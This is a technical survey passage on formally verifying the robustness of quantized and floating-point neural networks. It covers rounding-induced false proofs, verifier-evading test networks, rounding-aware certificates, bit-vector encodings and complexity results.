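A classifier's margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so a positive margin means the correct class scores higher. Suppose the margin is 0.37*a* + 0.37*b* − 0.63*c*, and each input can take any value from 0.95 to 1. Over the real numbers, the margin is smallest when *a* = *b* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, where it equals 0.703 − 0.63 = 0.073, which proves that it is always positive.

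If a device stores the weights and inputs as fixed-point numbers, the result depends on the number of fractional bits.

| Fractional bits | Step | 0.37 becomes | 0.63 becomes | Inputs become | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | none | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.125 |
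| 4 | 1/16 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.9375 to 1 | 0.078 |

The property holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three. With up to three bits, every input rounds to 1, so only the weights matter. When every input is 1, the real-valued margin is 0.11. Two-bit rounding lowers each 0.37 by 0.12 and raises 0.63 by 0.12, which reduces the margin by 0.36. One-bit rounding moves all three weights in the opposite direction and increases the margin by 0.39. A finer step lowers the maximum rounding error but doesn't determine its direction.

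With enough bits, the property must hold. Rounding changes each weight and input by at most half a step, and together these errors can change this margin by at most about 2.2 steps. With five fractional bits, that is 0.068, which is less than the margin of 0.073. Methods that prove bounds on quantization error extend this kind of calculation to whole networks.

### More bits do not always mean more robustness

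In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) encoded the robustness of fixed-point networks in bit-vector logic and checked it with SMT solvers. Their main finding is that robustness is not monotonic in the number of bits, so adding bits can make a robust network vulnerable.

Giacobbe and colleagues also showed that quantization can make a robust network non-robust, as in the example above, or a non-robust network robust. The second case occurs if the weight of *c* is changed from −0.63 to −0.73. The real-valued margin can then be as low as −0.027, so the property is false. With one fractional bit, the weight still rounds to −0.5, and the quantized network's margin is 0.5 for every allowed input. A counterexample to the real-valued network may therefore not violate the property on the device.

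Robustness does not always increase with the number of bits, so each quantized version of a network needs its own proof. An engineer cannot infer that the 8-bit version is robust from a proof for the 6-bit version, or use a binary search to find the smallest safe number of bits.

Testing is not a reliable substitute either. Giacobbe and colleagues found that existing methods for quantized networks often missed attacks. Beyond robustness, they showed that the number of bits can increase the gender bias of a network that predicts students' grades. In the first version of the paper, from 2019, they also compared how an inverted-pendulum controller behaved at different precisions.

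### Two smaller sources of error

Low-bit quantization changes a network deliberately, but a proof over the real numbers can be wrong even about an unquantized network, for two reasons. First, the verifier usually computes in floating point, and rounding errors can lead it to accept a false proof. Second, the deployed network usually computes in floating point too, so even a correct proof about the real-valued formula describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes.

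Floating-point rounding errors are far smaller than quantization errors. For a value near 1, 32-bit floating point rounds by at most about 6 × 10^-8, while a fixed-point format with four fractional bits can round by up to about 0.03, roughly half a million times as much. Exact arithmetic in the verifier removes the verifier's own rounding errors, but the network still rounds when it runs.

### False proofs from a complete verifier

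A complete verifier accepts an image as robust if the worst-case margin is positive, however small. If that margin is only 10^-7, rounding can make it negative. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically.

They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that translates the problem into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a solver that works in 64-bit floating point. The networks were small image classifiers with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They ran in 32-bit floating point on five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. For each test image, the search had three steps:

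1. It darkened the image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust.
2. It used the verifier to find the allowed variant with the smallest margin.
3. It made random changes of up to about 2 × 10^-7 to that variant, staying within the allowed region, until the network misclassified it or the search gave up.

Testing 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations gave 320 cases. The search found a misclassified image in 82 of them, 16 for MNIST and 66 for CIFAR-10. The implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the network already misclassified the variant the verifier returned.

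These numbers show that the guarantee has exceptions and that an attacker who can submit arbitrary images can find them. They do not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's ordinary answers are wrong, because the first step deliberately creates images at the edge of robustness. The experiment also doesn't separate the solver's rounding errors from the network's, and both can contribute to a false result.

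An incomplete verifier has some protection, because its loose bounds leave room for small errors. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. However, CROWN produced a false proof for a network that Jia and Rinard designed to mislead it. They also rejected the remedy of verifying a bound of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because for some networks the gap between the true bound and the claimed one could be much larger than 0.00001.

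An attacker who designs the network can also target the verifier's solver directly, as Zombori and colleagues did in 2021. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity ran eight verifiers on that network. MIPVerify and two others that also rely on optimization missed its hidden behaviour, while the verifiers based purely on bound propagation detected it.

### The order of addition

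Floating-point addition can give different results in different orders. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 2^24, the result rounds back to 2^24, and adding another 1 does the same. If it adds the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218.

Neural networks add up long lists of products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretically sound verifier, which correctly bounds the output of the real-valued network, from a practically sound one, which bounds every output that the deployed network can produce.

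They proved several results about the simplest possible case, a sum of fixed numbers:

- Interval arithmetic always contains the exact real-valued sum. It also contains the floating-point sum for the order in which the verifier adds.
- If the device may add in any order, some inputs and some choice of order for the verifier lead to an interval that misses a possible result. In the example above, a verifier that adds the two 1s first makes no rounding error and obtains an interval containing only 16,777,218. A device that starts with 2^24 outputs 16,777,216.
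- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result, so this simple rule does not make the lower bound safe.
- The same problem affects zonotope methods, which track how values depend on each other, even when they widen their intervals to allow for rounding.

A verifier could cover all orders of addition by finding the ones that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and his co-authors suspect that this is NP-hard. If the device always adds in one known order, bound propagation that follows that order and the device's rounding rules is sound.

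### Behaviour that depends on the environment

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built image classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on how the device does its arithmetic. The networks classify images normally in some environments and get almost all of them wrong in others. The change does not depend on the image, so testing more images in a single environment would not reveal it.

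The networks were modified versions of a robust MNIST classifier. Their accuracy was 98.11% normally and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active. One network's accuracy switched between these figures when the batch size changed from 1 to 10 on the same graphics processor and software.

A sound verifier should refuse to certify any image for such a network. The eight verifiers each checked 100 images.

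| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | None |
| Order of addition, easy case | All eight |
| Order of addition, harder case | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono |
| Order of addition, hardest case | None |

The other four verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Szász and his co-authors attribute the successes in the harder case to luck, since DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them may use wider intervals or happen to add numbers in a different order.

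The precision result matters most in practice, because most of the verifiers ran in 64-bit arithmetic, while deployed networks commonly run in 32-bit. The hardest case is more hypothetical, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments where Szász and his co-authors ran it. A sound verifier should still cover it, since other environments could use an order of operations that triggers the abnormal behaviour.

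All these networks were deliberately built to make verifiers give wrong answers, and some evidence suggests that ordinary networks are less affected. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated networks from the 2022 verification competition into C programs and reran the counterexamples that real-valued verifiers had found for 208 properties. For 206 properties, a counterexample still worked in 32-bit arithmetic. This result is not direct evidence about false proofs, but it suggests that rounding rarely changes the result for a network that nobody has tampered with. The risk is greater for someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

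### A certificate that allows for rounding

One way to make a proof valid for the deployed network is to bound the rounding error and subtract it from the margin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) did this for one of the kinds of verification that require the least computation.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the constant for a margin is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 1.5, so an image with a margin of 2 is robust at that distance. In general, an image is robust at distance ε if its margin exceeds *L*ε, where *L* is the constant and ε is the Euclidean distance over all the pixels. A single *L* has to cover the whole input space, so it usually overstates how much the margin can change near a particular image.

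Murray first tested whether this built-in caution is enough to offset the rounding errors, using an existing certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, which are too small to matter in practice. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the distances researchers normally use.

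The result changed when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray modified the networks so that their rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while the certifier's calculations stayed almost the same. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, but for 24 of these the search found a misclassified image within the certified distance. On CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

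The new check is

$$\hat{m}(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

Here *m̂*(*x*) is the margin that the floating-point network computes for the image *x*. The term *E*_ctr bounds the rounding error in that margin, and *E*_ball bounds the error for every input within distance ε of *x*. The proof first replaces the floating-point margin at *x* with the real-valued one, which differs from it by at most *E*_ctr. Moving to another input within ε changes the real-valued margin by at most *L*ε, and converting back to floating point there changes it by at most *E*_ball. The proof uses the real-valued network for the middle step because a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can change its output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical.

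Both error terms rest on a standard bound from numerical analysis. When a program adds up *n* products, the rounding error is at most

$$\left((1+u)^n - 1\right) \sum_i |w_i x_i|$$

plus a negligible term for extremely small numbers, where *u* is 2^-24 in 32-bit arithmetic. This bound holds for every order of addition. For the sum of 1, 1 and 2^24, it allows an error of about 3, which covers the difference of 2 between the two orders. It therefore avoids the search for the worst order, at the price of some slack. Murray's method carries the bound from layer to layer and also checks that no value becomes too large for the format.

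If the check succeeds, the network assigns the same class to every 32-bit input within the distance when it runs in standard floating-point arithmetic. The proof assumes that the activation function does not round, which is true of the ReLU, and does not cover fused operations or hardware with its own rounding rules. Murray verified the theory in the proof assistant Rocq for additions in a fixed order, but the Python program that performs the check has not been formally verified.

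The table shows the share of test inputs that each check certified. The check in the last column also runs the network in 64-bit precision to measure part of the error instead of assuming the worst case. HIGGS contains measurements of particle collisions, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Data set | Real arithmetic | With rounding bound | With rounding bound and measurement |
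|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after 5 seconds to about 3 minutes of preparation per network. Most data sets lost few of their certificates, but CIFAR-10 lost more than half, even though its network has the same architecture as the 62-class EMNIST network. The rounding bound grows with the size of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 input vectors are large relative to the distance that the certificate covers.

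The main alternative is ERAN, a set of tools that includes DeepPoly and allows for floating-point rounding. Murray ran a version of it on a graphics processor, adjusted to allow for less 32-bit rounding error than it should. This made almost no difference on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the share of images that the network classified correctly and the tool verified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. Murray describes DeepPoly as sound for floating-point execution, but tests by Szász and colleagues show that its soundness depends on how the device does its arithmetic.

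Neither tool certified any input in 16-bit floating point. These error bounds work when the rounding error is tiny compared with the margin, but become useless as the precision approaches that of quantized networks.

### Verifying the program itself

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs on the device. Its source code specifies the type of every number and the order of every addition, and general-purpose software verifiers already analyze C programs at this level of detail.

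Manino and colleagues give an example of an error such a tool can catch. Over the real numbers, the SoftSign activation function, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.00000286, because the denominator rounds up for the second input and makes the result slightly too small. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong about the program.

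A benchmark of 912 C programs tests how well eight software verifiers handle neural networks. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each is already known to satisfy or violate its stated property, and 450 satisfy it. Every verifier ran on every program, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per run.

On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, wrong answers for 3%, and inconclusive results for the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 errors that did not exist. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. All the paper's authors work on ESBMC, although they ran its competition version without changes. Only PeSCo made the most dangerous kind of mistake, reporting a faulty program as safe, and it did so ten times.

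The results were much worse for complete networks than for their parts. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers, which had 2 to 10 inputs. For complete networks, they solved less than 10% in every category, and 3% and 0% in the two categories from the verification competition. In one category, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems. For networks with layers wider than four neurons, it found violations but never proved that a network was safe.

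The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 problems but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave none. When a software verifier succeeds, it proves more than Murray's check, because its proof covers the actual code and can concern any property a programmer can write as an assertion. So far, however, software verifiers work only on networks far smaller than those Murray's method handles in milliseconds.

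### Why integer sums are easier

Integer addition involves no rounding, and a fixed-point neuron rounds only after its sum is complete, so two chips that add the products in different orders get the same total. A verifier therefore has to analyse only one function, which it can represent exactly.

Jia and Rinard recommended quantization as a way to obtain sound and complete verification, and Szász and colleagues also mentioned fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness. Jia and Rinard pointed out that quantization can serve this purpose even on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of a step *s*₀ and all weights are multiples of *s*₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of *s*₀*s*₁. As long as the hardware's error is less than half of *s*₀*s*₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

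Whether the order of integer additions affects the result depends on how the device handles large sums. An accumulator, the register that holds the running total, has a limited range, and some accumulators cap any sum that exceeds it. Suppose such an accumulator has 8 bits, holds values from −128 to 127, and has to add 100, 100 and −100. In that order, it caps the first sum at 127 and ends at 27. If it adds −100 second, it ends at the correct total of 100. An accumulator that wraps around gives the same result in every order, but that result is wrong if the true total is outside the range. If exceeding the range changes the result, a verifier that assumes unlimited integers is analysing a different function from the one the device computes.

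Overflow is fairly easy to rule out with a 32-bit accumulator. The product of two unsigned 8-bit numbers is at most 65,025, so the accumulator can add about 33,000 such products without overflowing. A neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image adds only 784. With a 16-bit accumulator, the sum of just two products of signed 8-bit numbers can overflow, so a verifier has to use the actual weights to bound the sum, or model the overflow exactly.

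The verifier and the device must also convert the total to the output format in the same way. For example, if the total is 136 and the device divides it by 16, the result is 8.5. A chip that rounds halves up outputs 9, while one that rounds halves to the nearest even number outputs 8. VerQ2's encoding gives 9, so its counts would not be exact for the second chip. In the next layer, a weight of 13 would turn this difference of 1 into a difference of 13 in the sum.

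The conversion must also come after the complete sum. Some programs split a large layer into parts, and if they round each part separately, the result depends on the split. For example, if a program divides by 16 and rounds halves up, converting two partial sums of 8 separately gives 1 + 1 = 2, whereas adding them first gives 16/16 = 1.

A proof about an integer network applies only if the deployed network uses integers for both its weights and its activations. Some devices store weights in a few bits to save memory but convert them back to floating point for the calculation, so the order of addition can again change the result.

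An engineer can test whether a device matches the verifier's model by running both on the same inputs and checking that they produce identical integers. With floating point, small differences are normal, so the same test needs a tolerance and can miss a real discrepancy.

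## Bit-vector solving and the complexity of exact verification (2020 to 2026)

An integer network is a finite circuit, and bit-vector logic can describe it almost instruction by instruction. Inputs, weights and sums are fixed-width machine words, and the logic includes processor operations such as multiplication, addition, shifts and comparisons. A solver can therefore search for violations without approximating the arithmetic, but the formulas are large and hard to solve. Researchers have disagreed about whether verifying an integer network is fundamentally harder than verifying a network over real numbers.

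### A quantized neuron in bit-vector logic

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, express the quantized neuron as three operations on machine words. With integer inputs *x*_j, weights *w*_j and bias *b*, these are

$$x' = \sum_j w_j x_j + b, \qquad x'' = \lfloor x' \cdot 2^{-k} \rfloor, \qquad y = \max\left(0,\; \min(2^N - 1,\; x'')\right)$$

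The second operation rounds down by shifting the word *k* places to the right, which drops the last *k* bits. The clamp takes two if-then-else expressions.

The example neuron with inputs 10 and 2 had a total of 150 after adding its scaled bias. In binary, 150 is 10010110, and shifting it right four places leaves 1001, which is 9. The clamp doesn't change this because 9 is between 0 and 63. If the device rounds to the nearest integer instead of rounding down, the formula adds half a step, here 8, before the shift. The result for 150 is still 9, but the result for a total of 155 changes from 9 to 10.

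The bit-vectors must be wide enough to hold the sum. The product of two *k*-bit numbers can take 2*k* bits, and adding *n* such products without overflow takes 2*k* + log₂(*n*) + 1 bits, rounded up. For 8-bit numbers and 100 inputs, that is 24 bits.

To solve such a formula exactly, an SMT solver replaces every operation with a circuit of logic gates, a step known as bit-blasting. The basic component is the full adder, which uses about five gates to add two bits and a carry from the previous column. Because the weights are constants, multiplication reduces to adding shifted copies of the input. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so 13*x* is 8*x* + 4*x* + *x*.

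The cost of one 8-bit neuron with 100 inputs is easy to estimate if the average weight has four ones in its binary form.

| Step | Circuit | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 products | 3 additions each, with 8 full adders per addition | 12,000 |
| Sum of the products | 99 additions, with 24 full adders each | 11,880 |
| Bias and rounding | 2 additions, with 24 full adders each | 240 |
| Shift | Wiring only | 0 |
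| Clamp | Tests of the upper bits and a choice of output | about 50 |

The total is about 24,000 gates. A SAT solver needs a variable for each gate and three or four clauses that relate it to the gate's inputs, or about 80,000 clauses in total. A binarized neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs about a quarter as many clauses when encoded with the sequential counter.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) points out that circuits for linear constraints grow only in proportion to the number of inputs times the word width. The number of clauses grows at the same rate, so formula size alone does not explain why bit-vector solving is difficult. A bigger obstacle is that the upper bits of the sum depend on long chains of carries, so the solver often can infer nothing about the neuron's output after setting a few input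 bits. Integer programming keeps the sum as one linear equation, and verifiers that use it have since outperformed bit-vector solving in direct comparisons.

Giacobbe and colleagues, who first used this encoding for multi-bit networks, made it practical for small networks by reordering the sums. Adding 100 products one after another creates a chain of 99 additions, whereas adding them in pairs creates a tree with seven levels. They also found that removing the last bit of every variable halved the solving time on average. In 2020, Marek Baranowski and colleagues proposed an SMT theory of fixed-point numbers but built only prototype solvers for it.

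### Simplifying the formula before solving it

Henzinger and colleagues kept the encoding but simplified the formula before passing it to the solver. They first used interval bound propagation to find the range of every neuron, and then applied three simplifications.

**Removing dead branches.** If a neuron's range lies entirely within the clamp's limits, the formula can omit the clamp. If the range is entirely at or below zero, the output is the constant 0, and if it is entirely at or above the upper limit, the output is the constant 2^N − 1. If the range crosses only one limit, one of the two if-then-else expressions is enough. For the example neuron, with the first input between 9 and 11 and the second between 1 and 3, the total lies between 131 and 169. The output cannot reach either limit, so both expressions disappear. (The paper's printed rule for this case swaps the lower and upper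 bounds, which anyone implementing it should correct.)

Bounds on a variable's value can reduce the number of bits needed to represent it. A variable with values between *lb* and *ub* needs only 1 + ⌈log₂(max(|*lb*|, |*ub*|) + 1)⌉ bits. For a range of 131 to 169, this is 9 bits, while the general formula for two 6-bit inputs gives 14.

Several neurons in a layer multiply the same input by their own weights, so the method shares multiplications between them. Once 3*x* has been computed for one neuron, shifting it by one place gives 6*x* for another without a second multiplication. The method also reuses results for equal and opposite weights. 6-bit weights have only 64 possible values, so such overlaps are common. Cheng and colleagues had similarly shared sums between binarized neurons, but this seldom works for multi-bit neurons because two of them rarely have more than one incoming weight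 in common.

The test network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, ten outputs and 52,650 parameters. Henzinger and his co-authors trained it with 6-bit quantization on MNIST and again on Fashion-MNIST. They compared their method with the encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues, using the SMT solver Boolector and the SAT solver CaDiCaL with both methods. The table shows how many robustness questions each method settled.

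| Largest change per pixel | MNIST, old encoding | MNIST, simplified | Fashion-MNIST, old encoding | Fashion-MNIST, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

On MNIST, the median time for a settled question fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The paper's claimed speedup of over three orders of magnitude is relative to a slower baseline, which used the older SAT solver Lingeling and had a median of 8,803 seconds. When both methods use the same SAT solver, the speedup is about 560 times. Even this probably understates the improvement, because each median covers only the questions that the method settled, and the old encoding settled mostly the easy ones.

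To find out which simplification mattered, Henzinger and his co-authors turned them off one at a time and repeated the 391 MNIST questions.

| Version | Questions settled | Total time on settled questions |
|---|---|---|
| All simplifications | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without narrower words | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without removal of dead branches | 88 | 83.2 hours |
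| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

Almost all the improvement came from removing dead branches. With only narrower words and shared multiplications, the solver settled 88 questions, fewer than the 115 it settled with the old encoding. Henzinger and his co-authors suspect that these two changes create extra links between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector runs before bit-blasting.

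Dead branches become rarer as the allowed changes to the pixels grow, so the solver again faces a formula close to the original one.

### Checking the network's C code

Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) took a more general approach with *QNNVerifier*, a tool that treats a quantized network as a C program. It works in five steps:

1. The tool converts the network from a standard format, such as ONNX or Keras, into C code.
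2. The user states the input region in `assume` statements and the required outputs in `assert` statements.
3. Frama-C, a program analysis tool, computes an interval for each neuron, and QNNVerifier adds these intervals to the code as further `assume` statements.
4. QNNVerifier replaces ordinary arithmetic with functions that imitate a chosen fixed-point format. It also replaces activation functions such as the sigmoid with look-up tables.
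5. The software verifier ESBMC translates the program into an SMT formula and calls a solver.

The order of steps 3 and 4 can affect soundness. An `assume` statement makes ESBMC ignore every run that violates it. If the intervals describe the floating-point program, rounding could push a fixed-point value outside its interval, and ESBMC would then skip that run even if it violated the property being checked. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021), the full study behind the tool, describes the conversion to fixed-point numbers first. That order avoids the problem if Frama-C analyses the converted code.

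The tool's main advantage is flexibility. It lets users choose which properties to verify, as software verifiers do, and it accepts both floating-point and fixed-point networks, with any activation function that a table can approximate. Song and colleagues describe it as the first open-source verifier that accounts for quantization in this way.

A small example from Sena and colleagues shows why the arithmetic functions must match the device. The network computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + 4*x*₂), and the property requires an output of at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits, cutting off the extra bits turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is about 2.69, which violates the property. Rounding to the nearest value would turn the inputs into 48/64 and 32/64, and the output would be 2.75, which satisfies it.

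The published C code also converts each product back to the chosen format before adding it to the sum. If a chip rounds only once, after the complete sum, the user must change the code to do the same for a QNNVerifier proof to be valid for that chip. The whole network must use one number format, although many quantized networks use different formats in different layers.

The look-up tables also introduce error. A table needs 1,001 entries to approximate the sigmoid to within 0.01 between −20 and 20. Sena and her co-authors tested tables with one, two and three decimal places on two small classifiers, one for iris flowers and one for vowel images. In one case, the coarsest table led to a counterexample that disappeared with two decimal places. With three decimal places, ESBMC ran out of memory on all 62 questions for which it had found counterexamples with two.

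They therefore used two decimal places and confirmed every counterexample by running it on the network without tables. A proof that no counterexample exists cannot be checked this way. It applies to the network with tables, so it is valid for the device only if the device uses the same tables or someone separately bounds the approximation error.

The classifiers had only 7 and 14 hidden neurons, but without simplifying expressions, ESBMC could not finish any query within 128 GB of memory. Frama-C's intervals made successful proofs up to 100 times faster but did not help ESBMC find counterexamples. Verification time generally increased with the number of bits up to about 16, with no clear trend beyond that. Verification outcomes varied irregularly with the number of bits, as Giacobbe and colleagues had found.

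The largest test used the 45 ACAS Xu networks and one safety property. QNNVerifier proved the property for all 45, while Marabou ran out of time on 13. Neurify, a verifier based on symbolic intervals, also proved all 45 but was slower on 24 of them when limited to one processor thread. QNNVerifier's advantage is less clear than it appears, because it may have verified networks that behave quite differently from those that Marabou and Neurify analysed. To avoid overflow, Sena and her colleagues used 28 of the 32 bits for the integer part, which left only four fractional bits. Song and colleagues print code for a network with the ACAS Xu input ranges in which one weight is about 0.026, and this weight becomes zero with a step of 1/16.

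### The PSPACE-hardness result

Besides introducing their faster encoding, Henzinger and colleagues proved a theorem about the problem's difficulty in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input.

A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A counterexample is the natural certificate that a network violates a property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe, but have not proved, that it is larger. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

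Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete when linear inequalities define the inputs and outputs. Henzinger and his co-authors proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard when a formula in bit-vector logic defines the unwanted outputs. They concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify, which would partly explain why verifiers for them handled only smaller networks. Later papers repeated this conclusion. Sena and her co-authors, for example, wrote that quantization had been proven to make verification computationally harder.

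The proof translates statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is" into verification problems. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For example, the statement "for every bit *a*, there is a bit *b* that differs from *a*" has two cases, *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, so the construction uses two-bit words, with one bit for each case. The network outputs the constant word 01 for *a*, and a free input supplies a word for *b*. The output condition requires the two words to differ in both positions. The input 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true.

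Reversing the order gives "there is a bit *b* that differs from every bit *a*." Here *b* must have the same value whether *a* is 0 or 1, so the network copies one bit of the input into both positions. Neither 00 nor 11 differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is false.

A statement with *k* "for every" variables has 2^k cases and needs words of 2^k bits. With 100 such variables, a word would have about 10^30 bits. This still counts as a small problem in the proof because the width is written as a number in the network's description, which takes only 31 decimal digits. No device stores words this long, and the theorem does not imply a similar result for a fixed width of 8 or 32 bits.

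Henzinger and his co-authors acknowledged that their logic can compare whole words bit by bit, which is more than most practical properties require. They proved only a lower bound and left the exact complexity open.

### Networks that are already quantized

In a May 2026 preprint, Alsmann and colleagues address what they call a widespread misunderstanding of this theorem. They separate two questions that earlier discussion had merged. One is whether the network is already quantized or comes with exact weights and a separate instruction about the number format. The other is whether the property uses linear inequalities or bit-vector logic.

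| Network | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format given separately, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format given separately, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

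A deployed network normally belongs in the second row, because its weights are already low-precision numbers. Checking its robustness requires only linear specifications, one for each of the other classes.

For an already quantized network, the problem is in NP because a nondeterministic program can guess an input, check that it lies in the allowed region, run the network on it and check whether the output violates the property. The input is short because each coordinate has no more bits than a weight, and the weights are written out in full in the network's description. Running the network and evaluating either kind of specification takes polynomial time.

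The proof of NP-hardness builds a network that evaluates a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron computing ReLU(1 − *x*) negates *x*. If *s* is the number of true literals in a clause, ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1) is 1 when at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds the results for all *n* clauses and subtracts *n* − 1, so it outputs 1 only if every clause is true. Finding an input that produces 1 therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. The weights are simple enough for even low-precision formats to represent, but the format needs enough integer bits to hold the sums.

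Alsmann et al. attribute the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language and not to quantization. Their table indicates that the increase also requires a bit width given separately in binary, because bit-vector specifications do not raise the complexity of verifying a network that is already quantized.

The proof for linear specifications with a separate format is less convincing than the others. It assumes that a program can quantize the network in polynomial time, but if the format has 2^100 bits, writing 1/3 in that format would take longer than polynomial time. The proof also applies a theorem about short solutions to linear programs, which holds for exact arithmetic, without showing how rounding affects it. This gap does not affect networks that are already quantized.

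### Reading numbers one bit at a time

For fixed-point formats given separately, Alsmann et al. had to show that polynomial memory is enough even when the numbers have exponentially many bits. Their method resembles adding two long numbers by hand, working from right to left and remembering only the current column and the carry.

They describe the network as a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between states. At each step, it reads one bit of every input and output, starting with the least significant. Its state records the current position, the carries of all the sums, and the information needed to check the rounding. The automaton guesses at the start which ReLUs will be active and how the results will round, then checks these guesses at the end.

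The size of a carry depends on the number of inputs and the size of the weights, but not on the number of bits. Each state therefore has a short description, although the number of states is exponential. A second automaton reads the same bits and checks the bit-vector specification. A violation exists if both automata accept some sequence of bits. A program can search for such a sequence in polynomial memory by generating states as needed instead of storing the whole automaton.

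This method works less well for floating-point numbers. Before adding two of them, a processor shifts the smaller number to align it with the larger one. If their exponents differ greatly, the automaton has to store a long run of bits until it reaches the matching position. If the exponent width is constant, the longest shift is also constant and the method still works. Without that restriction, Alsmann et al. prove only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, where certificates can be exponentially long. It is not known whether polynomial memory is enough. They also suggest building a practical solver from the automata, but have not done so.

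### Binarized networks and covered images

In June 2026, Goyal and Dutta examined how the complexity of verifying binarized networks depends on the allowed changes to an image. They allowed changes only within a rectangle of fixed size, which can be placed anywhere on the image. Deciding whether such a change can cause a misclassification is NP-complete if each pixel in the rectangle can change independently, but takes polynomial time if all the pixels in it must have the same colour.

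In the easier case, the rectangle has a fixed position and only its colour *c* varies. Each first-layer neuron then has a sum of the form *mc* + *q*, where *m* and *q* are constants, so its output can change only at *c* = −*q*/*m*. Later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, so their outputs can change only where a first-layer output does. With 200 neurons in the first layer, there are at most 201 colour ranges in which the network's answer stays constant, and one test in each range is enough.

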